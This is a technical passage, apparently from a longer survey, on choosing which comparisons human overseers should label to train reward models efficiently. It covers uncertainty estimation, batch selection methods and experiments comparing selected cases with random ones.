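The program can therefore rank comparisons by $p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z$. The factor $z^\top M^{-1}z$ is approximately the variance of the estimated reward difference between the two answers. Each comparison tests only one direction, so with 4,096 features the developer would need at least 4,096 labels before $M$ has an inverse. The Bayesian version avoids this requirement by starting $M$ at a prior matrix instead of at zero.

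Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 90% prediction corresponds to a reward difference of about 2.2 and a 10% prediction to $-2.2$. For the late-refund pair, the variance is therefore 4.8 and the score is $0.25\times 4.8 = 1.2$. One label shrinks the volume of the confidence region by about a third. If the uncertainty about the weights is Gaussian (bell-shaped), the information gain is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+1.2)$, or 0.57 bits, close to the 0.53 from the ensemble. The greeting pair scores 0 by both methods.

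*Reviving The Classics* (2025) describes the score as a balance between exploring the feature space and avoiding trivial comparisons. When the model gives one answer a 99% chance of winning, $p(1-p)$ is 25 times smaller than at 50%. The lower score makes sense if the model is right, but $p$ comes from the same model that the labels are meant to correct. Some designs drop $p(1-p)$ and sum $zz^\top$ alone, but *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* objects that the result is not guaranteed to be optimal.

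The formula also assumes that the features stay fixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* meets this condition by freezing the language model and training only the final reward weights. If the developer trains the whole network, the features change and $M$ becomes outdated. D-optimal design has the advantage of speed, at least when the program scores sets of comparisons together. In *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019), mutual information, the quantity BALD uses, took 100 to 1,000 times as long as greedy D-optimal design, though it sometimes produced better predictions.

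| Predictions for the first answer | Entropy (bits) | Committee vote | Variance | Information gain (bits) | D-optimal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 1 | Arbitrary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 51%, half 49% | 1 | Even | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 1 | Even | 0.16 | 0.53 | 1.2 |
| All 95% | 0.29 | Unanimous | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the overseer would choose the second answer in the last row. A label there would correct every model at once, but no score in the table gives it priority. How often this happens depends on where the different predictions come from.

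### Estimating model uncertainty in large networks

The direct method is to train several complete networks from different random starting points, often on different random subsets of the labels. Their predictions should agree where the labels determine the answer and differ elsewhere. But five copies of a reward model with 9 billion parameters have 45 billion parameters to train and store, and each copy has to score every candidate.

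Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, kept one network of that size and attached many small ones to it. A reward model with this kind of adjustable output is an epistemic neural network. The large network computes the features once, and a main head turns them into a reward. Each of 100 ensemble members adds two small networks of its own, so member $k$ assigns the reward

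$$r_k(x,a) = r_0(x,a) + f_k(x,a) + g_k(x,a).$$

$r_0$ is the main head's reward, $f_k$ is a network with fixed random weights, called a prior network, and $g_k$ is a network trained on the labels. The prior network gives each member an arbitrary bias in how it scores every answer. During training, $g_k$ learns to cancel that bias wherever the labels contradict it. Where there are no relevant labels, the biases remain and the members' scores differ. Together, the added networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

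For each request, their program generated 16 responses and chose the pair whose 100 predicted choice probabilities had the highest variance. One request asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", much like the two greetings. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where a choice shows what the rater wants. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the rater.

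Dropout is easier to set up. The program switches off a random part of a single network on each pass and measures how much the prediction varies between passes. Zhou and Biyik cite earlier studies that found this variation approximates model uncertainty poorly.

Zhou and Biyik's own method tracks uncertainty along only 200 directions in parameter space, because a full Gaussian description of uncertainty about 9 billion parameters would need a table with about $8\times10^{19}$ entries. They wrote the parameters as $\theta = \theta_* + Az$, where $\theta_*$ is a trained starting point, $z$ contains 200 numbers, and the matrix $A$ converts them into changes to the whole network. They took the 200 directions from the path that the parameters followed during early training. The table then has 40,000 entries, and an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for revising an estimate as measurements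 arrive, updates it after each comparison. The program can draw as many reward models from the resulting Gaussian as the selection score needs.

Over 12 simulated control tasks with 60 labels each, this method was about five times as fast as a five-member ensemble and predicted preferences at least as well. Most of the networks had two layers of 64 units, and the labels were synthetic. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of a large language model. The method also assumes a single overseer, and none of the methods they compared did well on labels from a crowd.

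A developer can also prompt a language model to rate its own confidence. This needs no ensemble, but a single number has the same weakness as entropy, because the model could output 50% for both the greeting and the late refund. Repeating the prompt doesn't fix this. The replies vary because the model samples words at random, while its parameters stay the same, so the variation doesn't show how much a new label would change the model. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, add that pretraining teaches a language model to represent uncertainty about the next word, which differs from uncertainty about what an overseer prefers.

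### Mistakes that every model shares

Disagreement within an ensemble reveals only the errors that its members don't share. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$, the expected variance between members is $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. At a correlation of 0.9, disagreement reflects a tenth of the error variance. Adding members makes the estimate of that tenth more accurate but doesn't reveal the rest.

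Language models fine-tuned from one pretrained network are likely to have highly correlated errors. Gleave and Irving built ensembles of such models to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people preferred. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained network, with 417 million parameters in the main experiment and a randomly initialized last layer. They then trained the whole copy, counting each comparison either twice or not at all. To select training data, they drew 16 comparisons at random, chose one to label, and repeated this until they had 4,096 labels. They tried choosing the comparison with the prediction nearest 50%, the one with the highest variance between members, and the one with the highest reward according to a randomly chosen member. None of these methods did significantly better than random selection.

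Gleave and Irving suspected that the first rule failed because of label noise, which varied a great deal between comparisons and was often large enough to drown out model uncertainty. Variance should have avoided that problem, so they checked whether it tracked the ensemble's actual error. They replaced the human labellers with a model trained on the full set of human labels, so they knew the exact probability of every answer. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. At best, variance accounted for about 13% of the variation in error.

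Even so, the predicted probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. A model's confidence can be right on average without indicating which predictions are wrong, and active selection requires that information.

Gleave and Irving think the members were too similar because they started from the same pretrained network. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, which also keeps the members alike. They did not test this explanation by pretraining several networks separately. They also noted that random selection may be hard to beat on a task as narrow as judging summaries. They extrapolated from the rising correlation and suggested that thousands of members might be enough. But if the members share the same errors, the correlation should level off well before 1.

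More recent results complicate this explanation but don't settle it. The 100 ensemble members in Asghari and colleagues' experiment also share a pretrained network, yet choosing responses by the variance among members still improved training. But some of the members' disagreement comes from fixed random networks, and a simulated rater gave the labels. The paper reports better assistants, but that doesn't show how closely the variance tracked the reward model's errors. A direct test would compare an ensemble built from one pretrained network with an ensemble of the same size built from several.

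### Confident errors that uncertainty scores pass over

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied a setting where confident errors make training worse. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on maths problems, and the training program could obtain the correct answer to only 20% of them. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem. When the program didn't have the correct answer, it treated the most common answer among the eight as correct and rewarded the solutions that reached it.

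When the researchers trained the model on majority answers alone, its performance rose at first and then collapsed. A wrong majority answer earns a reward, so the model gives it more often, which produces more wrong majorities. Training stayed stable when they left out the problems with a wrong majority, so those errors were the main cause of the collapse.

Their score measures how far the correct answer would change the training signal. The training method gives each solution an *advantage*, its reward minus the average for the eight solutions, divided by their standard deviation. Write $A$ for the eight advantages calculated from the correct answer and $\tilde A$ for those calculated from the majority answer. The *corrective advantage gap* is

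$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A\rVert_2,$$

the length of the difference between the two lists.

Suppose seven solutions to a problem give the answer 12 and one gives 15, which is correct. Treating the majority answer as correct rewards exactly the wrong solutions, so every advantage has the wrong sign and the gap takes its maximum value, 5.66. The entropy of the answers is only 0.54 bits. For another problem, eight solutions split 3, 2, 2 and 1 among four wrong answers. The entropy is higher, at 1.91 bits, but the gap is only 2.83, because the correct answer would remove the training signal rather than reverse it. Ranking by entropy would put the second problem first for labelling, although the first does twice as much damage by this measure.

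If all eight solutions give the same wrong answer, the gap is 0. The training method learns only from differences within the group, so it neither reinforces the error nor corrects it. Even a program with access to every gap would leave unanimous mistakes unlabelled.

Nobody can calculate the gap without the correct answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict it from the language model's internal activations, the lengths of the solutions and the split between answers. One classifier estimates whether the majority is right. The program keeps the majority answer for the problems that look most reliable, 10% to 25% of them in the maths experiments. The other classifier estimates the gap for the remaining problems, and the program buys correct answers where the estimate is highest. It discards everything else. The researchers call this method CARE. These are the average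 scores on six maths benchmarks, in per cent, for three sizes of the Qwen3 model:

| How the program chose the 20% | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Lowest average word probability | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| Highest entropy of the answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| True gap (needs every correct answer) | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
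| Correct answers for all problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Entropy beat random selection for one of the three model sizes. At 4 billion parameters, the true gap's closest rival beat random selection by only 0.6 points. Choosing by the true gap added about 3 and 4 points for the two larger models and nothing for the smallest. Part of this advantage comes from never using a label on a problem whose majority answer is already correct. To account for this, the researchers ran a separate comparison in which every method chose only among problems with a wrong majority answer, and the true gap still did best.

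Selection explains only part of CARE's lead. For the two larger models, CARE discarded 55% of the problems, while the other methods trained on the majority answer to every unlabelled problem, even when that answer was wrong. Those methods did better when they trained only on the labelled problems. Selection did help, because CARE's results got worse when it chose which problems to label at random from those that looked unreliable.

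The labels in these experiments were correct answers to maths and logic problems, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the size of the gains may not carry over to human approval. The method might still apply, since a developer could train a classifier on past cases where the overseer contradicted a confident reward model and use it to look for more. CARE's classifiers learn only from labelled problems, all of which had looked unreliable, so the developer would also need labels for a few randomly chosen cases from the group rated reliable.

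## Choosing a set of cases to suit the budget and the decision

The simplest way to fill the overseer's daily batch is to take the 100 cases with the highest scores, but the overseer can then spend most of the day repeating an answer. Suppose all 100 cases are nearly identical comparisons about late refunds, each with an information gain of 0.53 bits. Their scores add up to 53 bits, but the ensemble has only 1 bit of uncertainty about late refunds, so the 100 labels can't give it more information than that.

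### Scoring the batch as a whole

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score all the cases in a batch together. Their score is the information that the whole set of answers carries about the model:

$$I(y_1,\dots,y_b;\omega) = H(y_1,\dots,y_b) - \sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}h(p_{ik}).$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer to case $i$, $\omega$ is the model's parameters, $p_{ik}$ is model $k$'s prediction for case $i$, and $H$ is the joint entropy of all $b$ answers. If two cases are near-duplicates, the answer to one largely predicts the answer to the other, which lowers $H$.

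Suppose the models also disagree about whether the assistant should mention a discount. Half predict an 80% chance that the overseer prefers the answer with the discount and half predict 20%, and this split is unrelated to the one over late refunds. A discount comparison then has an information gain of 0.28 bits. If the program adds up separate scores, two late-refund comparisons get 1.06 bits and one of each kind gets 0.81, so it picks the two late-refund comparisons. But the joint information gain from those two is only 0.74 bits, while the mixed pair's is still 0.81.

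There are too many possible batches to check them all, so BatchBALD builds one greedily. It starts with the highest-scoring case and keeps adding whichever case raises the joint information most. In the example, it picks a late refund, then a discount, then another late refund. It makes that last choice because a second label on late refunds adds 0.21 bits, while a second label on discounts adds 0.18. Each repeated label adds less information than the one before, so the greedy batch always has at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the information in the best possible batch.

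The calculation takes a lot of computation because $H$ covers every combination of answers, and 100 comparisons have about $10^{30}$ combinations. Kirsch and colleagues calculated $H$ exactly for roughly the first four cases in a batch and estimated it from 10,000 random combinations after that. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) gives a faster approximation for large batches.

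To test the effect of duplicates, Kirsch and colleagues put three slightly different copies of every image into a dataset of handwritten digits. When cases were chosen in batches of ten, taking those with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random, while BatchBALD still worked well. On the ordinary dataset, BatchBALD needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 120 when taking the highest individual scores. It also did nearly as well as picking one case at a time and retraining after each label. Kirsch and colleagues warn that BatchBALD works poorly when some classes are much more common than others in use, because it selects cases to learn about all classes equally. This limitation applies to an assistant, since most of the requests it receives are routine.

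### Distances and gradients

Joint information is only as good as the ensemble's uncertainty estimates. Core-set selection, which Sener and Savarese proposed in 2018, doesn't use them at all. A network turns each case into a list of features $g(x)$, and the program looks for a labelled set $S$ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\max_{x\,\in\,\text{pool}}\ \min_{x'\in S}\ \lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert.$$

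The k-center method chooses cases to minimise the largest distance from any case in the pool to its nearest labelled case. Its greedy version repeatedly adds the case farthest from everything labelled so far, so it leaves near-duplicates of labelled cases until last. But it doesn't check whether the reward model already predicts a case correctly, and the farthest case may just be a garbled message.

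BADGE, a method from 2020, combines uncertainty with distance. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, describe it as applying k-means++, a rule for choosing starting points in clustering, to gradients of the model's error. For each candidate, the program assumes that the model's favoured answer is correct and calculates how training on that label would change the final layer. In a reward model with fixed features, the length of this gradient is

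$$(1-p_{\max})\,\lVert z\rVert,$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the favoured answer and $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features. At a 50% prediction the length is half that of $z$, and at 99% it is a hundredth.

The program then draws cases one at a time, with probability proportional to the squared distance between a case's gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. Near-duplicates have almost the same gradient, so the program rarely draws two of them. Cases the model is sure about all have gradients near zero, so the program rarely draws more than one of those. BADGE needs only one model, but like entropy, it can't separate label noise from model uncertainty.

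*Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) describes an algorithm that balances usefulness and diversity, with a guarantee on the result. GIST sets a minimum distance between cases, picks the most useful case, rules out every case closer to it than that distance, and continues with the cases that remain. It does this for many minimum distances and keeps the best set. That set has at least half the value of the best possible set. Finding one with more than 56% is NP-hard, so an efficient method for doing so probably doesn't exist. Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach built GIST to shrink large training datasets, not to choose cases for people to label. Its guarantee also takes the usefulness scores as given, so it doesn't help if they are wrong.

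### Few labels and many labels

The best cases for a batch also depend on how many labels the developer already has. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that typical cases help most when the developer has few labels, and unusual cases help most when it has many.

In their example, 80% of cases are easy to learn, and the error on them after $m_1$ labels is $e^{-m_1}$. The other 20% are hard and need ten times as many labels, so the error on them is $e^{-0.1m_2}$. The total error is

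$$0.8\,e^{-m_1} + 0.2\,e^{-0.1\,m_2}.$$

At the start, a label on an easy case reduces the total error 40 times as fast as a label on a hard one. If $m$ labels are sampled at random, $m_1 = 0.8m$ go to easy cases and $m_2 = 0.2m$ to hard ones. The advantage of easy cases then disappears at $m = \ln 40/0.78$, or about 4.7, after which the developer should favour hard cases. If both kinds of case took 100 times as many labels to learn, the switch would come at about 470. Hacohen and colleagues left open how to find this point in a real task.

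TypiClust, a method for small budgets, needs no labels to start. A network first learns features from the unlabelled pool. The program then divides the pool into as many clusters as there will be labels, counting those already collected. From each of the largest clusters without a label, it picks the most typical case, the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

Hacohen and colleagues tested TypiClust on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 10 labels. A training method that also learned from the unlabelled photographs reached 93.2% accuracy, which they report as a 39.4% improvement over random selection. The other selection methods they tried did not improve on random selection. TypiClust did worse when they picked a random case from each cluster or picked typical cases without clustering.

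While labels are scarce, choosing the most uncertain cases would work poorly even with better uncertainty estimates, at least for image classifiers that learn from scratch. Hacohen and colleagues tested whether the method fails because a model with 10 labels estimates its uncertainty badly. They trained a separate network on the whole labelled dataset and used its more reliable estimates to choose the most uncertain cases for a new network. This did even worse than the usual uncertainty methods. A reward model built on a pretrained language model has already learned a great deal, so it may need typical cases for only a short time.

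A developer could try to detect when to switch strategies. Hacohen and Weinshall proposed a test for this, SelectAL, in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023). Bae and colleagues object that SelectAL requires retraining the model many times, and they got inconsistent results when they tried to replicate it.

Their own method, Uncertainty Herding, changes gradually instead. It chooses the labelled set $S$ to maximise

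$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} U(x_n)\,\max_{x'\in S}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert g(x_n)-g(x')\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

$U(x_n)$ is the model's uncertainty about case $n$ in the pool, and the second factor measures how similar that case is to its nearest labelled case. The similarity is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the radius $\sigma$. An uncertain case therefore counts as covered if the overseer has labelled a similar case.

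Two adjustments adapt the method to the budget. First, the program sets aside some labels and uses them to correct overconfident predictions. With few labels the model predicts badly, so after correction its uncertainty is nearly the same everywhere and the program chooses cases for coverage alone. Second, the program sets $\sigma$ to the smallest distance between any two labelled cases. This distance shrinks as labels accumulate, until each labelled case covers only itself and the program picks the most uncertain cases.

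Bae and colleagues report that Uncertainty Herding matched or beat the best existing methods in essentially all their experiments on five image datasets. If a random first batch from an assistant's log happens to contain two almost identical requests, $\sigma$ drops close to 0 at once and the method switches to pure uncertainty far too early. Curated image datasets mostly avoid this problem, and a developer working with a log can avoid it by removing near-duplicates first.

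### Cases that the model cannot learn

A model can remain uncertain about a case because it cannot learn from the case's label. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found many such cases in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. They tried eight selection methods with five models on four datasets. Apart from one slight gain on a small dataset, the methods did no better than random selection, and some did worse. Core-set selection, which avoids picking near-duplicates, also failed, so near-duplicates were not the main cause of the poor results.

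The methods kept choosing questions that the models failed to learn. Some required reading text in the picture, such as "What is the first word on the black car?" Some needed outside knowledge, and others had several correct answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" Karamcheti and colleagues call these collective outliers because they occur in groups rather than in isolation. Removing these questions from the pool let active selection reach the same accuracy with fewer labels.

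They found these questions by tracking the model's confidence in each question's answer during training. For outliers, this confidence was low and hardly changed. The method requires answers, so a developer can't use it on an unlabelled pool. But they can use it on the first few labelled batches, then exclude cases similar to the outliers it finds from active selection.

For an assistant, an equivalent would be requests that depend on an attached photograph when the reward model reads only text. Labelling more of these requests would not improve the reward model's predictions, but they should stay in the random audit because the assistant may still be answering them badly.

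### Rewards that affect the agent's choice

So far the aim has been a reward model that predicts well across the whole pool. But an agent only needs to identify the best action available to it, so errors about actions it would never choose do no harm.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund after 35 days. The reward model estimates a reward of 5 for granting it, 4.8 for offering store credit and 0 for replying with a joke, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The estimate for the joke is the most uncertain, so a program designed to make every estimate accurate would ask the overseer to rate the joke.

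If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the difference between the joke and the refund has a mean of $-5$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5^2+2^2}=2.06$. The joke therefore has a 0.8% chance of being better than the refund, while store credit has a 39% chance. A developer who could learn the exact difference between the refund and store credit, and pick the better one, would gain 0.19 in expected reward, compared with 0.005 for the refund and the joke. Asking the overseer to compare the refund with store credit is therefore more useful.

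Scores designed for comparisons don't necessarily find it. If the assistant could also reply with a poem, with the same estimate as the joke, the D-optimal score would be $0.25\times 8 = 2$ for joke against poem but only 0.12 for refund against credit. The program would therefore ask the overseer to choose between two replies that the assistant should almost certainly never send.

This reasoning depends heavily on the standard deviations. If the joke's true standard deviation is 4 instead of 2, the joke has an 11% chance of being better than the refund, and learning about it is worth 0.21, slightly more than learning about store credit. Gleave and Irving's ensembles estimated this kind of uncertainty poorly, so a developer who ignores options that seem unlikely to be best could miss a good one.

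*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to agents that take many actions in a row. Its method, IDRL, keeps a range of plausible reward functions and does the following for each question.

1. It draws several reward functions from that range and trains a policy for each. These are the candidate policies, each of which might be the best one.
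2. It finds the two candidates, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, whose difference in expected total reward, $G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2)$, is most uncertain.
3. It asks the overseer the question whose answer carries the most information about that difference.

The joke would be the best reply under fewer than 1% of the reward functions drawn in the first step, so it would seldom become a candidate. In Lindner and colleagues' own example, a robot has four moves to collect food for a person and can take either of two good routes. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn.

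They also tested IDRL on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, with a program in the role of the overseer. These are the average shortfalls in total reward, compared with the best policy, after 20 questions:

| How the program chose questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward everywhere | 13.3 | 17.2 |
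| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL with candidates trained only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions to learn about the reward everywhere did no better than choosing them at random. IDRL found better policies, though its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. Its first questions were about places near the start, and it asked about places farther along only as the robot learned to reach them.

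An IDRL run took about 40 hours, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the simpler methods, mostly because IDRL keeps retraining the candidate policies. On a wider set of movement tasks, IDRL was better on average but did worse than random questions in a few. Lindner and colleagues also note that a reward model trained for one environment may not carry over to others. For an assistant whose requests change every month, some accuracy about options it doesn't currently use is worth the extra effort.

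Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, found a similar waste in algorithms for language models. These algorithms favour responses whose reward is uncertain but might be high, and people then compare two of them. Li and Yan consider three possible responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. If the good response doesn't come up early, the policy may keep producing the two bad ones, because their rewards relative to the good one are still uncertain. The overseer then keeps comparing the two bad responses, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

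One such algorithm provably has at least a 16% chance of staying well below the best policy for up to $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model. With a maximum reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.02$, a typical value, that is more than $10^{21}$ rounds.

Comparing each new response with one from the original model avoids this problem but can create another. If the original model is poor, the new response nearly always wins, and the overseer rarely compares two good responses. To fix this, Li and Yan take one response from the current policy and the other from the previous round's policy. As both policies improve, the overseer compares better responses.

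With this rule, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. For small $\beta$, the growth is close to $\sqrt{T}$. The proof covers a fixed list of responses to a single request, and the bound grows at least as fast as the square of the list's length. A language model can give so many possible answers that the bound gives no usable figure. The examples of wasted comparisons are probably more useful to a developer.

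### Google's ad-safety loop

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a system at Google that combines several of these ideas. It trains language models to recognise ads that break its policies, such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of ads in production. One round works like this:

1. A language model with a written definition of clickbait labels a large number of ads.
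2. A program clusters the ads labelled clickbait and those labelled benign separately, and looks for clusters that overlap.
3. Within each overlap, it finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have opposite labels. If there are too many for the budget, it gives priority to pairs that cover more of the space of ads.
4. Human experts judge these ads.
5. The developers split the expert labels at random, use one part to train the model further and the other to test it, and start again with the improved model.

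Similar ads with opposite labels lie near the model's decision boundary, where the model is likely to mislabel one of them. Taking pairs from many overlaps keeps the batch diverse. The loop ends when the model agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with each other, or when it stops improving.

Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

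where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The correction matters when one label is rare. Two raters who each call 95% of ads benign would agree on 90.5% of them by chance, so actual agreement on 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47.

They trained two models on a simpler and a harder task. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 labels per task from crowd workers. The loop used about 400 to 450 expert-labelled ads for training on the simpler task and 250 on the harder one, plus about 250 and 150 for testing. The table gives each model's agreement with the experts:

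| Task | Model size | Crowd labels | Selected ads with expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Simpler | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 |

A few hundred labels improved the larger model a lot but the smaller one hardly at all. All the models stopped improving well below the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.81 on the simpler task and 0.78 on the harder one.

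These results don't show how much of the gain came from selection, because the labels also came from better raters. The crowd workers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the simpler task and 0.41 on the harder one, so the comparison models learned from many labels that the experts would have rejected. Krause and Chang also report that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' kappa is above about 0.8. The share of violations among the ads differed too, at about 5% in the crowd data and about 40% in the selected data.

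Some selection was necessary, because at a violation rate below 1%, 400 random ads from production would contain fewer than 4 violations, while the selected ads contained about 160. But a simpler rule, such as sending the experts a mixture of ads that the model had labelled clickbait and benign, might have achieved much of this increase. To separate the effect of selection from that of expert labelling, Google could have had experts label a few hundred random ads and crowd workers label the selected ones. The test ads also came from the loop, so the kappas measure performance on confusing ads, not on ordinary traffic.

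*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's later system looks for rare ads that are offensive only next to a particular search. It starts from ads that people have labelled offensive and links them to ads with similar images or landing pages. It then spreads the label along these links to find borderline ads. People labelled several thousand of these to train a large model, which then labelled millions more to train a small, fast one. The small model reduced the number of offensive ads shown by over 80% compared with the old filter, according to an automatic rater. It also had a new architecture and far more training data, so we can't tell from this figure how much the choice of cases helped. Because the method starts from known offensive ads, it is unlikely to find a kind that resembles none of them.

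## Experiments comparing chosen cases with random ones

Google's ad study changed the raters and the choice of ads at the same time, so its gains could have come from either. To measure what selection adds, researchers train two copies of a model on equal numbers of labels from the same source, using cases chosen by a program for one copy and cases drawn at random for the other. Several groups have run this experiment on preferences between responses, and their results conflict on how much selection helps and which pairs are worth showing to the overseer.

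### From video clips to language models

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues selected which pairs of video clips to ask a person about. Their program drew many pairs, had each reward model in an ensemble predict the person's choice, and asked about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. To see which parts of the method mattered, they removed them one at a time, using labels from a program that knew the true reward. Random pairs did better than chosen ones on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and thought it would be better to pick questions by the expected value of their answers.

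Gathering all the labels at the start was more clearly harmful. In Pong, an agent trained that way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. In this study, the timing of the labels seems to have mattered more than the choice of clips.

In 2024, two groups applied selection to language models. Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model fixed and chose comparisons for the reward model based on the reward model's uncertainty. According to Asghari and colleagues, this improved the reward model significantly. Muldrew and colleagues chose comparisons for training the language model directly, using a rule that other researchers have since tested against random selection. Asghari and colleagues estimate that this line of work reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of requests than their own work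 covered.

### A tenfold saving with a simulated rater

Their own experiment is the most favourable large result for selection. It started from a version of Google's Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, which had learned to imitate example answers but had not yet learned from comparisons. There were 200,000 training requests on topics such as writing, coding and maths, with one comparison for each. Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

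1. Offline training collects every comparison on responses from the starting model, fits the reward model, and then trains the policy.
2. Periodic training repeats this every 25,600 comparisons, with responses from the latest policy, and retrains both models from their starting points each time.
3. Online training updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each request, the policy writes 16 responses, and the rater compares two of them picked at random.
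4. Information-directed exploration does the same, but the rater compares the two responses whose predicted outcome varies most across the 100 ensemble members.

A policy's win rate was the probability that the rater preferred its answer to the starting model's, averaged over 1,000 new requests. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

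That tenfold saving combines the effects of online training and selection. The fair baseline for selection is online training with random pairs, which uses the same number of responses and almost the same updates. The ensemble version also has a larger output network, but the other procedures did not improve when the researchers gave them one. Online training with random pairs already did much better than offline training, and choosing the pairs did better still. But the paper shows the win rates as curves and doesn't report how many random pairs it takes to match 20,000 chosen ones. If it took 40,000, selection would account for a factor of 2 and online training for a factor of 5.

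Part of the online gain also comes from a change to the training rule. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. In the usual rule, the policy becomes more likely to give a response if the reward model gives it more than a 50% chance of beating the other one, and less likely if the chance is below 50%. The size of the change is proportional to

$$p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon,$$

where $p$ is that predicted chance. The researchers added the small positive number $\epsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge, and the collapse stopped. Offline training did not use the nudge, so the comparison with it doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh responses either.

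The paper's other headline number, a thousandfold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after $n$ comparisons with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

choosing $a$ and $b$ separately for offline training and for exploration. The fitted curves predict that exploration with 1 million comparisons would match offline training with 1 billion. With 200,000 training requests and one comparison each, the offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many comparisons as the experiment contained. The prediction is also sensitive to the fit. If the offline exponent $b$ were 10% larger and the curve still passed through the same point at 200,000, the saving would be about 460-fold.

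All the labels in this experiment came from a simulated rater, a reward model trained on human feedback. It scored both responses, then picked one at random with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so the label noise had exactly the form built into the learning program. Asghari and colleagues also used this simulator to measure the final win rates. They chose one much larger than the models they trained so that its preferences would be hard for those models to copy, as human preferences may be. This makes the test harder, but it doesn't reproduce tired raters, careless mistakes or disagreement between people.

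The random baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be, because it sometimes pairs two answers that mean the same thing. Sixteen answers from one model often include several such duplicates, like the "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." that the ensemble ranked lowest, and a rater's choice between them provides almost no information. A program could easily discard these pairs and pick at random from the rest, without an ensemble. The paper doesn't include this baseline. If it worked nearly as well as the ensemble, most of the benefit would come from avoiding duplicates, and the developer wouldn't need good estimates of uncertainty.

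### No consistent gain without a reward model

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little benefit from selection with a different training method and a different selection score. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the policy itself as one, with the implicit reward

$$\hat r(x,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}.$$

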